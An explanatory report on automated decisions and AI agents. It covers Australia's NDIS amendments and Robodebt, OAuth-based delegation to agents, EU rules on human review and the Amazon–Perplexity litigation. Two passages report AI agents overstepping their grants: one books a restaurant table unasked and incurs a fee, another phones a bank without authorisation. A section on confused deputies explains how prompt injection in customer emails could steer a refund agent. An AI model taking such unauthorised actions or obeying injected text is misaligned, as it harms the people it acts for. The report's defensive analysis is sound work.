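- Section 59C(2) lets the minister add any other provision of the statute to the list by legislative instrument. If the provision involves evaluation, the minister need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". In theory, the whole scheme could become automated this way. The government replied that it had listed only provisions where it already knew how the automation would work, and that Parliament could disallow later additions. It was considering age and residency checks for new applicants.
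- Only the CEO may substitute a decision, and the CEO cannot pass this power on. Staff who see an obvious mistake cannot use it to correct the mistake, and the CEO has no duty to consider requests. The government chose this rule so that responsibility would stay at the top of the agency. It may do so, but one person cannot examine many of the errors in 660,000 daily claims.
- Failure to follow the safeguards does not invalidate a decision. If the agency forgets to tell someone that a program rejected their claim, the rejection stands. According to the government, the alternative would put thousands of payments in doubt each day over clerical errors.

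Brennan and colleagues also feared that rules on substitution and planned changes to support assessments would weaken appeals. They report that in 2024–25, 73% of NDIS cases before the Administrative Review Tribunal ended with a changed decision. The figure covers only people who thought it worth appealing, so it doesn't measure how often the agency errs overall, but it shows how much an appeal can matter. According to the memorandum, existing rights of review continue whether a human or a program decides. The bill does not create a right of review where the statute gives none.

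The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists only one change on automation, a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. According to the memorandum, those details are the proposed standard operating procedure. This gives disability groups at least a week to read it, but the CEO has no stated duty to respond to them. The Senate's changes of 18 August, summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), dealt with fraud, debts, assessments and many other matters, but not automation.

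The department's *Introduction into parliament* records that Parliament passed the bill the next day and that it became law on 20 August. The final law thus appears to keep all the features that the UTS researchers opposed (automated evaluation, the minister's power to extend the list and the CEO's exclusive power of substitution), although they did gain seven days' notice.

### Robodebt

A provision of this kind lets a program use only powers that an office-holder already has. This limit became clear in Australia through the scheme known as Robodebt, under which the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019.

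The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that welfare recipients had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients declared their income every fortnight, because their benefit depended on it, but the tax office's figures usually covered a much longer period, often a whole year. Before Robodebt, officials tended to ask employers for payslips when the two did not match. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients and left them to explain the difference, sometimes for work they had done years before. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, a program spread the tax office's total evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the average.

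In a hypothetical case, a worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. The worker's earnings for the year total A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight over all 26 fortnights. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| While on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
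|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$3,900 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$3,900 |

The worker declared all their earnings correctly and owes nothing, but receives a demand for A$3,900. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can be badly wrong for the many people on benefits who have casual or seasonal jobs.

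Annual averaging was inaccurate, but its more basic defect was that it could not prove a debt under social security law. The law calculated entitlement from each fortnight's income, and a person owed a debt only if they had received more than they were entitled to. An annual average is not evidence of what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The department had to establish that a debt existed, yet it treated a recipient's silence as sufficient proof. Brennan and colleagues describe this as reversing the burden of proof. They add that people could not see how the department had calculated the sum, so they had little practical chance of disputing it.

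Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 already let the department's head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treated those decisions as the head's own. But the head had no power to declare a debt based on an average alone, and so could not authorize a program to do it. A demand that rested only on averaging lacked a proper basis even if the amount happened to be right.

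The courts did not rule on the scheme until late 2019. Deanna Amato, a former student whom the department had pursued for about A$2,750, challenged the demand with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court, by consent, declared the demand invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed that sum. Nothing supported the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Just over a week earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

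When Justice Murphy approved the class action settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had already agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, but the 2015 cabinet proposal indicated that no new law was necessary. In 2018 a law firm told the department in draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left the advice as a draft. Members of the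 administrative appeals tribunal had been setting aside debts based on averages since 2017. An appeal would have produced a more authoritative ruling, but the department did not appeal and carried on with the scheme. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after learning of their alleged debts.

The commission's evidence about what officials had known led to a new claim on behalf of the victims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

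The NDIS law partly responds to this history. The CEO must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the CEO could validly do, which might include getting legal advice on the program's rules and testing it before use. Failing to take those steps does not by itself make a decision invalid, but a decision that the CEO had no power to make would still be invalid, and people could challenge it in court. A repeat of income averaging would therefore be just as unlawful under the new law, but somebody would still have to bring the case. In Amato's time, that took more than four years from the scheme's start.

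### A general framework

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Brennan and colleagues report that by 2024, 46 provisions in federal statutes already let computers make decisions, and that many of these provisions had no particular safeguards. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but had published neither conclusions nor a draft when the UTS researchers wrote to the Senate committee at the end of May 2026. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to lead the work.

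Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the NDIS amendments became law. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would set a single standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to be open about where they automate decisions, people would have to oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them, and anyone affected would have a right to a fast review. Chaney argues that Parliament otherwise fixes one system at a time after the public complains, as it did with an aged care tool whose results assessors could not change.

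Her proposal would fill a gap in the NDIS law, which does not let staff replace a decision they can see is wrong. More than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, but she consulted mainly in her own electorate, so the figure may not reflect national opinion. In Australia, a bill from an individual member rarely becomes law without the government's support. Unless one of the two efforts succeeds, each new statute will continue to set its own rules on which decisions a program may make and who can correct them.

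## How people and companies authorise an AI agent

A shop can let software pay its refunds without needing a statute. When the customer service manager tells the refund agent to "handle refunds politely and within policy", that instruction grants it authority. But the agent cannot pay anyone until the payment service accepts its credential, which may contain little more than the label "payments: write". The customer sees neither the instruction nor the credential, so she relies on what the agent tells her, and the law determines whether she can hold the shop to it. A private grant of authority therefore has three layers (an instruction, a credential and a legal relation with outsiders), and much of what the shop intended is lost between them.

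| What the shop intended | In the instruction | In the credential | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds | "Handle refunds" | "payments: write" | A returns page with a chat window |
| Follow the returns policy | "Within policy" | Nothing | The published policy |
| Be polite | "Politely" | Nothing | The replies she gets |
| At most £200 per order and £5,000 per day | Only if the policy includes the limits | Nothing | Nothing |
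| Stop on 31 March | Nothing | An expiry time, probably a different one | Nothing |

The credential can also give the agent powers the manager never mentioned. If "payments: write" covers every outgoing payment, the refund agent can pay the shop's suppliers.

Instructions in ordinary language can cause trouble even when the credential works as intended. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) recounts a Forbes report of an investor who asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The assistant, which was also able to book tables, booked one, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee.

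### What an OAuth token contains

Many online services issue credentials through OAuth 2.0, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012. It lets a program use part of someone's account without having the password. For example, a shop could let an AI agent that handles refunds use part of the shop's account with a payment company.

1. The refund agent's software sends the manager's browser to the payment company's login page, with a request that names the software and the permission it wants.
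2. The manager logs in there, so the software never receives the password.
3. The page shows the manager which program is asking and for what. The manager agrees or refuses.
4. If the manager agrees, the payment company sends the browser back to the software with a short-lived code.
5. The software exchanges this code for an access token, usually after proving its own identity.
6. The software attaches the token to each payment request. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the operation.

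In another version, meant for programs that act on their own account, an administrator registers the software beforehand and nobody sees a consent page.

The standard does not specify a token format. One common format lists the token's issuer, the program it is for, the account it concerns, the service that should accept it and its expiry time. It also lists the permissions, which OAuth calls scopes. These are short labels, unlike the scope of a grant, which is everything the grant covers. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them.

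The payment company uses the same predefined labels for all its customers, so "Payments: write" can name a type of operation but not why the shop allows it or who may receive the money. The token works for any number of payments. It also expires at a set time, so if the refund agent finishes its last refund at 10:05, a token that lasts until 11:00 stays usable for another 55 minutes. Some programs also receive a refresh token that lets them get new access tokens without asking the manager again.

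These gaps matter more for AI agents than for older software. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, while an AI agent can come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand. A conventional refund program with the same token would do only what its programmers wrote.

The payment company can still enforce the £200 limit in its own settings, because its service makes the final decision on each request. But then the limit is stored apart from the consent, and someone has to keep the two consistent. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets a program include details such as an amount and a payee when it asks for permission. This helps only if the payment company has defined those fields and checks them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, found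 that the main protocols for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other still standardise only coarse scopes.

### Three ways to record more of the grant

One proposal is to write the limits into a signed credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* builds on verifiable credentials, in which an issuer signs a claim, a holder keeps it and a verifier checks the signature. Here the shop could sign a statement that this refund agent may refund up to £200 per order until 31 March. The payment company would use the shop's public key to confirm that the shop had issued the statement and that nobody had altered it. Signing would not make a vague term such as "within policy" any easier to check.

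A signed approval can cover only a single operation. In one system that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and executes only the operation that matches. This fixes the recipient and the amount, and the AI agent never holds a reusable key. If the shop's manager had to approve every refund this way, it would take up staff time.

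Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, instead treat delegation as a relation between a user and an AI agent, which the service looks up whenever the AI agent asks to do something. In simplified form, the service allows action *x* only if three conditions hold at that moment:

allow(*x*) = the user may do *x* **and** the delegation is in force **and** *x* is within the delegated scope

An employee could let an email assistant read her mailbox only while the assistant runs inside the company network. The same request from outside would fail, without anyone having to replace a token. The company keeps its existing rules, since the new conditions only add to them. If a shop took away a manager's access to refunds, an AI agent that depended on that access would lose it too. Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs and speed tests on large synthetic models. This evidence cannot show whether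 a real company would keep its records of delegations accurate.

The third approach works on the instruction. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes that companies write a "delegation contract" for each workflow. It is an internal record rather than a legal agreement, and it has six elements, which the shop might fill in like this:

| Element | Possible entry for the refund agent |
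|---|---|
| Purpose | Repay customers whom the returns policy entitles to a refund |
| Permissions | Read orders; pay refunds; no access to supplier payments |
| Evidence | A matching order, and a photo or proof of return |
| When to stop and ask a person | Refunds above £200, contradictory records, signs of fraud, a repeated complaint |
| Autonomy | Pays without approval only if all the evidence is present |
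| When to approve the arrangement again | After a new model, a policy change or an incident |

Holmström worries mainly that companies infer authority from competence. An AI system that drafts good billing replies is given a button for sending them, then write access to customer records, and each change looks like a convenience. He therefore treats each increase in autonomy as a new authorisation decision that needs its own evidence. A record of that decision preserves the purpose of the access, which credentials usually omit, but it cannot block a payment, so a company would need both the record and a credential that matches it.

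### What narrowing can guarantee

The refund agent may pass tasks to sub-agents, so its limits have to survive further grants. Let *S*ₙ be the set of all individual actions that the delegate at step *n* may take. Attenuation requires, at every step,

*S*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₙ

An agent may delegate only actions that it is allowed to take itself. For example, a refund agent that may refund up to £200 on any order may let a sub-agent refund up to £50 on kettles. Because the rule applies at every step, no agent further down the chain may do anything the first agent could not.

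Cryptography can enforce this without a call to the issuer at each step. Zhou and Zhang mention a system that uses macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014. The issuer computes a first signature *t*₀ from a secret key. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction *c* and compute a new signature:

*t*ₙ₊₁ = HMAC(*t*ₙ, *c*ₙ₊₁)

HMAC is a function that combines a key with a message in a way nobody can feasibly reverse. The refund agent can add the restriction "at most £50" and pass on only the new signature. The sub-agent can add further restrictions, but it cannot remove that one without the earlier signature. The payment service knows the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check every restriction.

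Attenuation does not protect a total, however, even if every sub-agent receives far less than the refund agent's £5,000 per day. If ten sub-agents each receive £1,000 per day, together they may spend

10 × £1,000 = £10,000 per day

or twice what the shop allowed. Further delegation makes this worse. If each sub-agent gave its full £1,000 limit to ten more, those hundred could spend £100,000. The £200 limit has the same weakness, since two sub-agents could each refund £150 on one order.

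The shop could require the sub-agents' limits to add up to no more than £5,000, which would give each of them £500. It can check this when it makes the grants, but if one sub-agent got all the complaints about a faulty kettle one day, it would have to stop at £500 with the other £4,500 unspent. A shared running total avoids this problem, but the shop then has to check every payment against it, and two payments that arrive together might both pass before either is counted. One budget-tracking system in Zhou and Zhang's survey guarantees its combined limits only if it admits requests one at a time.

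*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions and enforcement while the system runs as the two main unresolved gaps. A signed chain of ever narrower grants is therefore good evidence of what each delegate may do, but weak evidence of how much they can spend together.

### The confused deputy

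Even if a program's permissions are narrow, someone who lacks them can get the program to use them on their behalf. A program misused in this way is called a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

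The refund agent is in a similar position, because it reads messages from people who have no authority over the shop's money. A customer's email can supply an order number or describe the damage, but it cannot authorise a refund. The AI model receives both the email and the manager's instruction as text, however, and may act on either. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions that an AI agent follows, as a way around authorisation. A valid token shows who passed authority to whom, but not where the information behind an action came from. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracing both for each action.

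Attenuation reduces the damage a misleading email can do. If the sub-agent that reads emails has no power to pay, the email cannot make it send money directly. The sub-agent could still pass a false summary to the refund agent, so the shop would have to check the summary against its own order records.

### When an internal limit does not bind outsiders

A customer dealing with a company's AI agent knows nothing about the tokens or delegation contracts that authorise it. In English law, a human agent can bind a company through actual authority, which comes from what the company and the agent have agreed, or through apparent authority, which comes from what the company leads an outsider to believe.

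In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director named Kapoor hired architects for a property company. The board had never appointed him managing director, but it had let him act as one. The Court of Appeal made the company pay the architects, because a managing director would normally have the power to hire them and they had relied on the impression the company gave. They did not have to investigate its internal arrangements.

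Apparent authority has to come from the impression the company gives, so human agents cannot usually gain powers just by claiming to have them. An outsider who knows of a restriction on an agent's powers cannot ignore it.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court may therefore skip the question of apparent authority and treat a program's message as coming from the company that uses it.

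Suppose the shop labels its refund agent "Refunds Manager" and puts it on the official returns page. The agent offers a customer £260 if she sends back a coffee machine, and she posts it the same day. On either approach, the internal £200 limit would probably not help the shop, because the title and the page suggested that the agent had authority to settle refunds, and the customer had no notice of the limit. Treating the program as an instrument may leave the shop more liable. A human clerk does not gain authority to approve £10,000 by falsely claiming to have it, but if the program's messages are the shop's own, the shop itself has made the claim. An absurd offer would still fail if the customer knew it was a mistake. The simplest protection is to tell customers, before they rely on an offer, that staff must confirm refunds above £200. That notice would not reduce any refund the law already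 guarantees them.

Electronic transactions law deals with a more basic objection, that software cannot make a contract when no human took part. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999). Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. England has no general statute of this kind, and its courts apply ordinary contract law.

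These rules make automated contracts possible, but they do not settle what happens when software makes a bad bargain. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. Because the program only followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer knew to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake. That test is harder to apply to an AI agent that composes each offer as it goes.

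The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), where a legislature adopts it, generally attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party cannot rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The £260 offer would probably stand under this rule, but an offer of £26,000 would not.

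### AI agents inside other companies' accounts

The shop owns the money it lets its refund agent spend. A customer who sends an AI assistant into her Amazon account is in a weaker position, because she uses the account on Amazon's terms. Her assistant may do only what she could do by hand, which satisfies attenuation. But the right to use an account does not obviously include the right to let someone or something else use it.

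Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over this in the US courts. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to operate in Amazon's store. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had repeatedly refused to make Comet identify itself. Amazon sued days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

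Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access and ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company called Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended her order while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

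On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Its central finding about the assistant was that "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to identify a person. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

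The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had permission. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal, so the ruling does not establish a right to delegate. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the outcome could differ if an AI company's own servers contacted the platform directly, or if an AI agent acted with more autonomy.

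Amazon then urged the Ninth Circuit to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request. It argued in a brief that the ruling made it unclear when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does, and that the judges had not given weight to evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant (summarised in MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). That control may vary with the user's instruction, because the assistant chooses where to shop unless the user names a store such as Amazon.

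On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). No later ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The August decision therefore stands, and Perplexity may keep operating on Amazon while the case goes back to the lower court. Neither court has reached a final judgment.

Users could now be at risk, because if they are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users. He worries that websites could surround everyday activities with contractual traps, but he also notes that Amazon had made its refusal clear. A contract claim can succeed even when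 a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray recall that the data company hiQ won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the same Act, then lost on LinkedIn's user agreement and accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a qualified right for account holders to act through an automated proxy. The user could revoke the proxy's authority at any time, and the proxy could never exceed the user's own permissions. The paper compares three arrangements in an economic model. If platforms can refuse any AI agent, users and developers invest too little, because a platform can wait until they depend on it and then shut them out or demand a share of the gains. If users can insist on any AI agent, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Under the third arrangement, a platform must admit AI agents that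 meet verifiable standards, such as those for security, record-keeping and request rate, and may refuse the rest.

In the model, both sides have reasonable arguments, but its simulations use assumed values and do not estimate what would happen at Amazon. Much would also depend on who set the standards. If Amazon certified the AI agents that compete with its own services, it could regain most of the veto the scheme is meant to remove.

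By late October the dispute had reached banks. Vogel reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, refused to let in unvetted outside agents, and that Schwab was blocking unauthorised ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly. One AI agent phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. If the customer had never asked for the call, even a full right to delegate would not have authorised it.

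## When a system's recommendation becomes the decision

A decision system that is only allowed to recommend can still settle the outcome if the employee who decides accepts nearly everything it suggests. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Judges still make the decision, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the program's scores gave its developer, Northpointe, some of the power that the state used to hold.

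### From output to outcome

Suppose the shop's refund agent recommends refunding £260 for a faulty coffee machine. Refunds above £200 need the finance approver's consent, so the decision is formally hers. How much of the decision she actually makes depends on what happens between the recommendation and the payment.

The person approving refunds may see only "Refund £260, faulty pump", which gives her no basis for disagreeing. With the photo, the customer's messages and the order history, she could form her own view. But if the refund agent turns down some customers and closes their cases itself, she never sees those refusals and cannot correct them.

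She also needs enough time to check the requests. If 120 arrive and she has two hours for them, she has one minute for each. Comparing a photo with an order takes perhaps four minutes, so she can check 30 properly and has no time for the other 90.

Disagreeing with the system may also take more effort than agreeing. If an employee can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a reason and find a manager to reject it, she will probably object only to obvious mistakes. Written reasons are useful to anyone who later reviews the decision, so her employer could ask for a short one whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation.

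Finally, she may not be able to change the result at all, as was the case for Australia's aged care assessors. A deadline can have a similar effect. If she doesn't answer within 24 hours, the shop treats that as approval and pays automatically.

The point at which someone actually decides can move without any change in job titles. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, by Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues, describes such shifts in case studies of aviation, adult social care and driver monitoring.

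### Four functions and ten levels

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automated work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For deciding, they used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped to develop in the 1970s:

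1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

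The shop's arrangement for refunds above £200 looks different on each function:

| Function | Who does the work | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The refund agent picks the messages and photos that the approver sees | High |
| Analysing | The refund agent judges whether the photo shows a fault | High |
| Deciding | The refund agent suggests an amount and the approver accepts or rejects it | Level 5 |
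| Acting | The payment service pays as soon as she accepts | High |

"A human approves every large refund" describes only the third row. The refund agent has already chosen and interpreted the evidence, so the approver could decide freely and still be wrong because of a photo she never saw. If the refund were paid automatically after 24 hours, the third row would move to level 6.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to keep automation low for high-risk decisions, even where a computer gathers and analyses the information. They worried that people stop checking a system that is usually right and lose the skill to take over when it fails. Because their scale classifies a system's design, a system whose operator approves everything unread is still rated level 5, where the computer acts only if a human approves. In practice it is close to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs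 the human.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

European law restricts decisions that no human really makes, so it matters whether a person decides in practice or only formally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

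A company could try to avoid all this by having an employee take the final step. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court called OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

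The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. It was, the judges answered, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 has three conditions, and they found all of them met:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
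- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score without human judgement.
- It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges also had a practical reason for treating the score as the decision, which was to put the duty to explain it on the company that has the information. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had no right to an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA. The bank would have owed her an explanation but could not have given one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

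The judgment does not ban credit scores, but a score with this much influence must fall under one of the three exceptions. The Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law supplied one. The judges also did not say how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. Following it in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a lender that overruled a third of low scores would be harder to classify.

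### How the rule has changed since

A review by an employee takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is real. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the review to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. According to a commentary on SCHUFA published by Mondaq, the reviewer must actually deliberate. In 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber and found that staff involvement in dismissing drivers for suspected fraud had been little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects a later €825 million fine against Uber with automated decisions under Article 22.

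The Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The company that makes such a decision must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. Handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or a court must weigh that claim against the person's right to know. PwC Legal advises lenders that rely on SCHUFA scores to provide meaningful explanations and genuine human intervention.

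Regulators have started to apply these rulings. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an article on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, describes an Austrian case from September 2025. An energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the agency KSV1870. The Austrian regulator reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved. It accepted that the supplier needed an automated check to enter into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer and no other exception applied, so the regulator barred it from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent. The same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to people who asked why a computer had rejected their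 credit card applications.

Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data, remain tightly restricted. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it.

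In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's main changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position, so the existing article still applies.

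The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer's working conditions. Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. A compromise text postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring until 2 December 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the simplified AI rules final approval in June 2026.

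### Whether reviewers correct the advice or follow it

All these rules assume that a person who can disagree will do so when it matters. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public solved sums and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if they chose well.

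One group of participants decided alone. Another got advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind of AI was advising them.

Participants picked the applicant with a much better grade from the AI only about 55% of the time, hardly more often than a coin toss would have. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Their results were about the same as those of people without any AI:

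| Task and type of AI | Average result with advice | If they had followed the advice | Average result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.8 | 119.8 | 109.1 |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 | 114.9 | 109.1 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.1 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.1 |

The lending figures are points repaid on a 100-point loan, and the hiring figures are sums solved correctly. The third column may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same pool of applicants.

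Participants often ignored the AI's advice, but it still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans overall. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic one turned it into a bias against women and also made participants less likely to choose Italians. In their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants were averse to the algorithm rather than too trusting. These human reviewers rejected useful advice and also failed to stop some of the discrimination.

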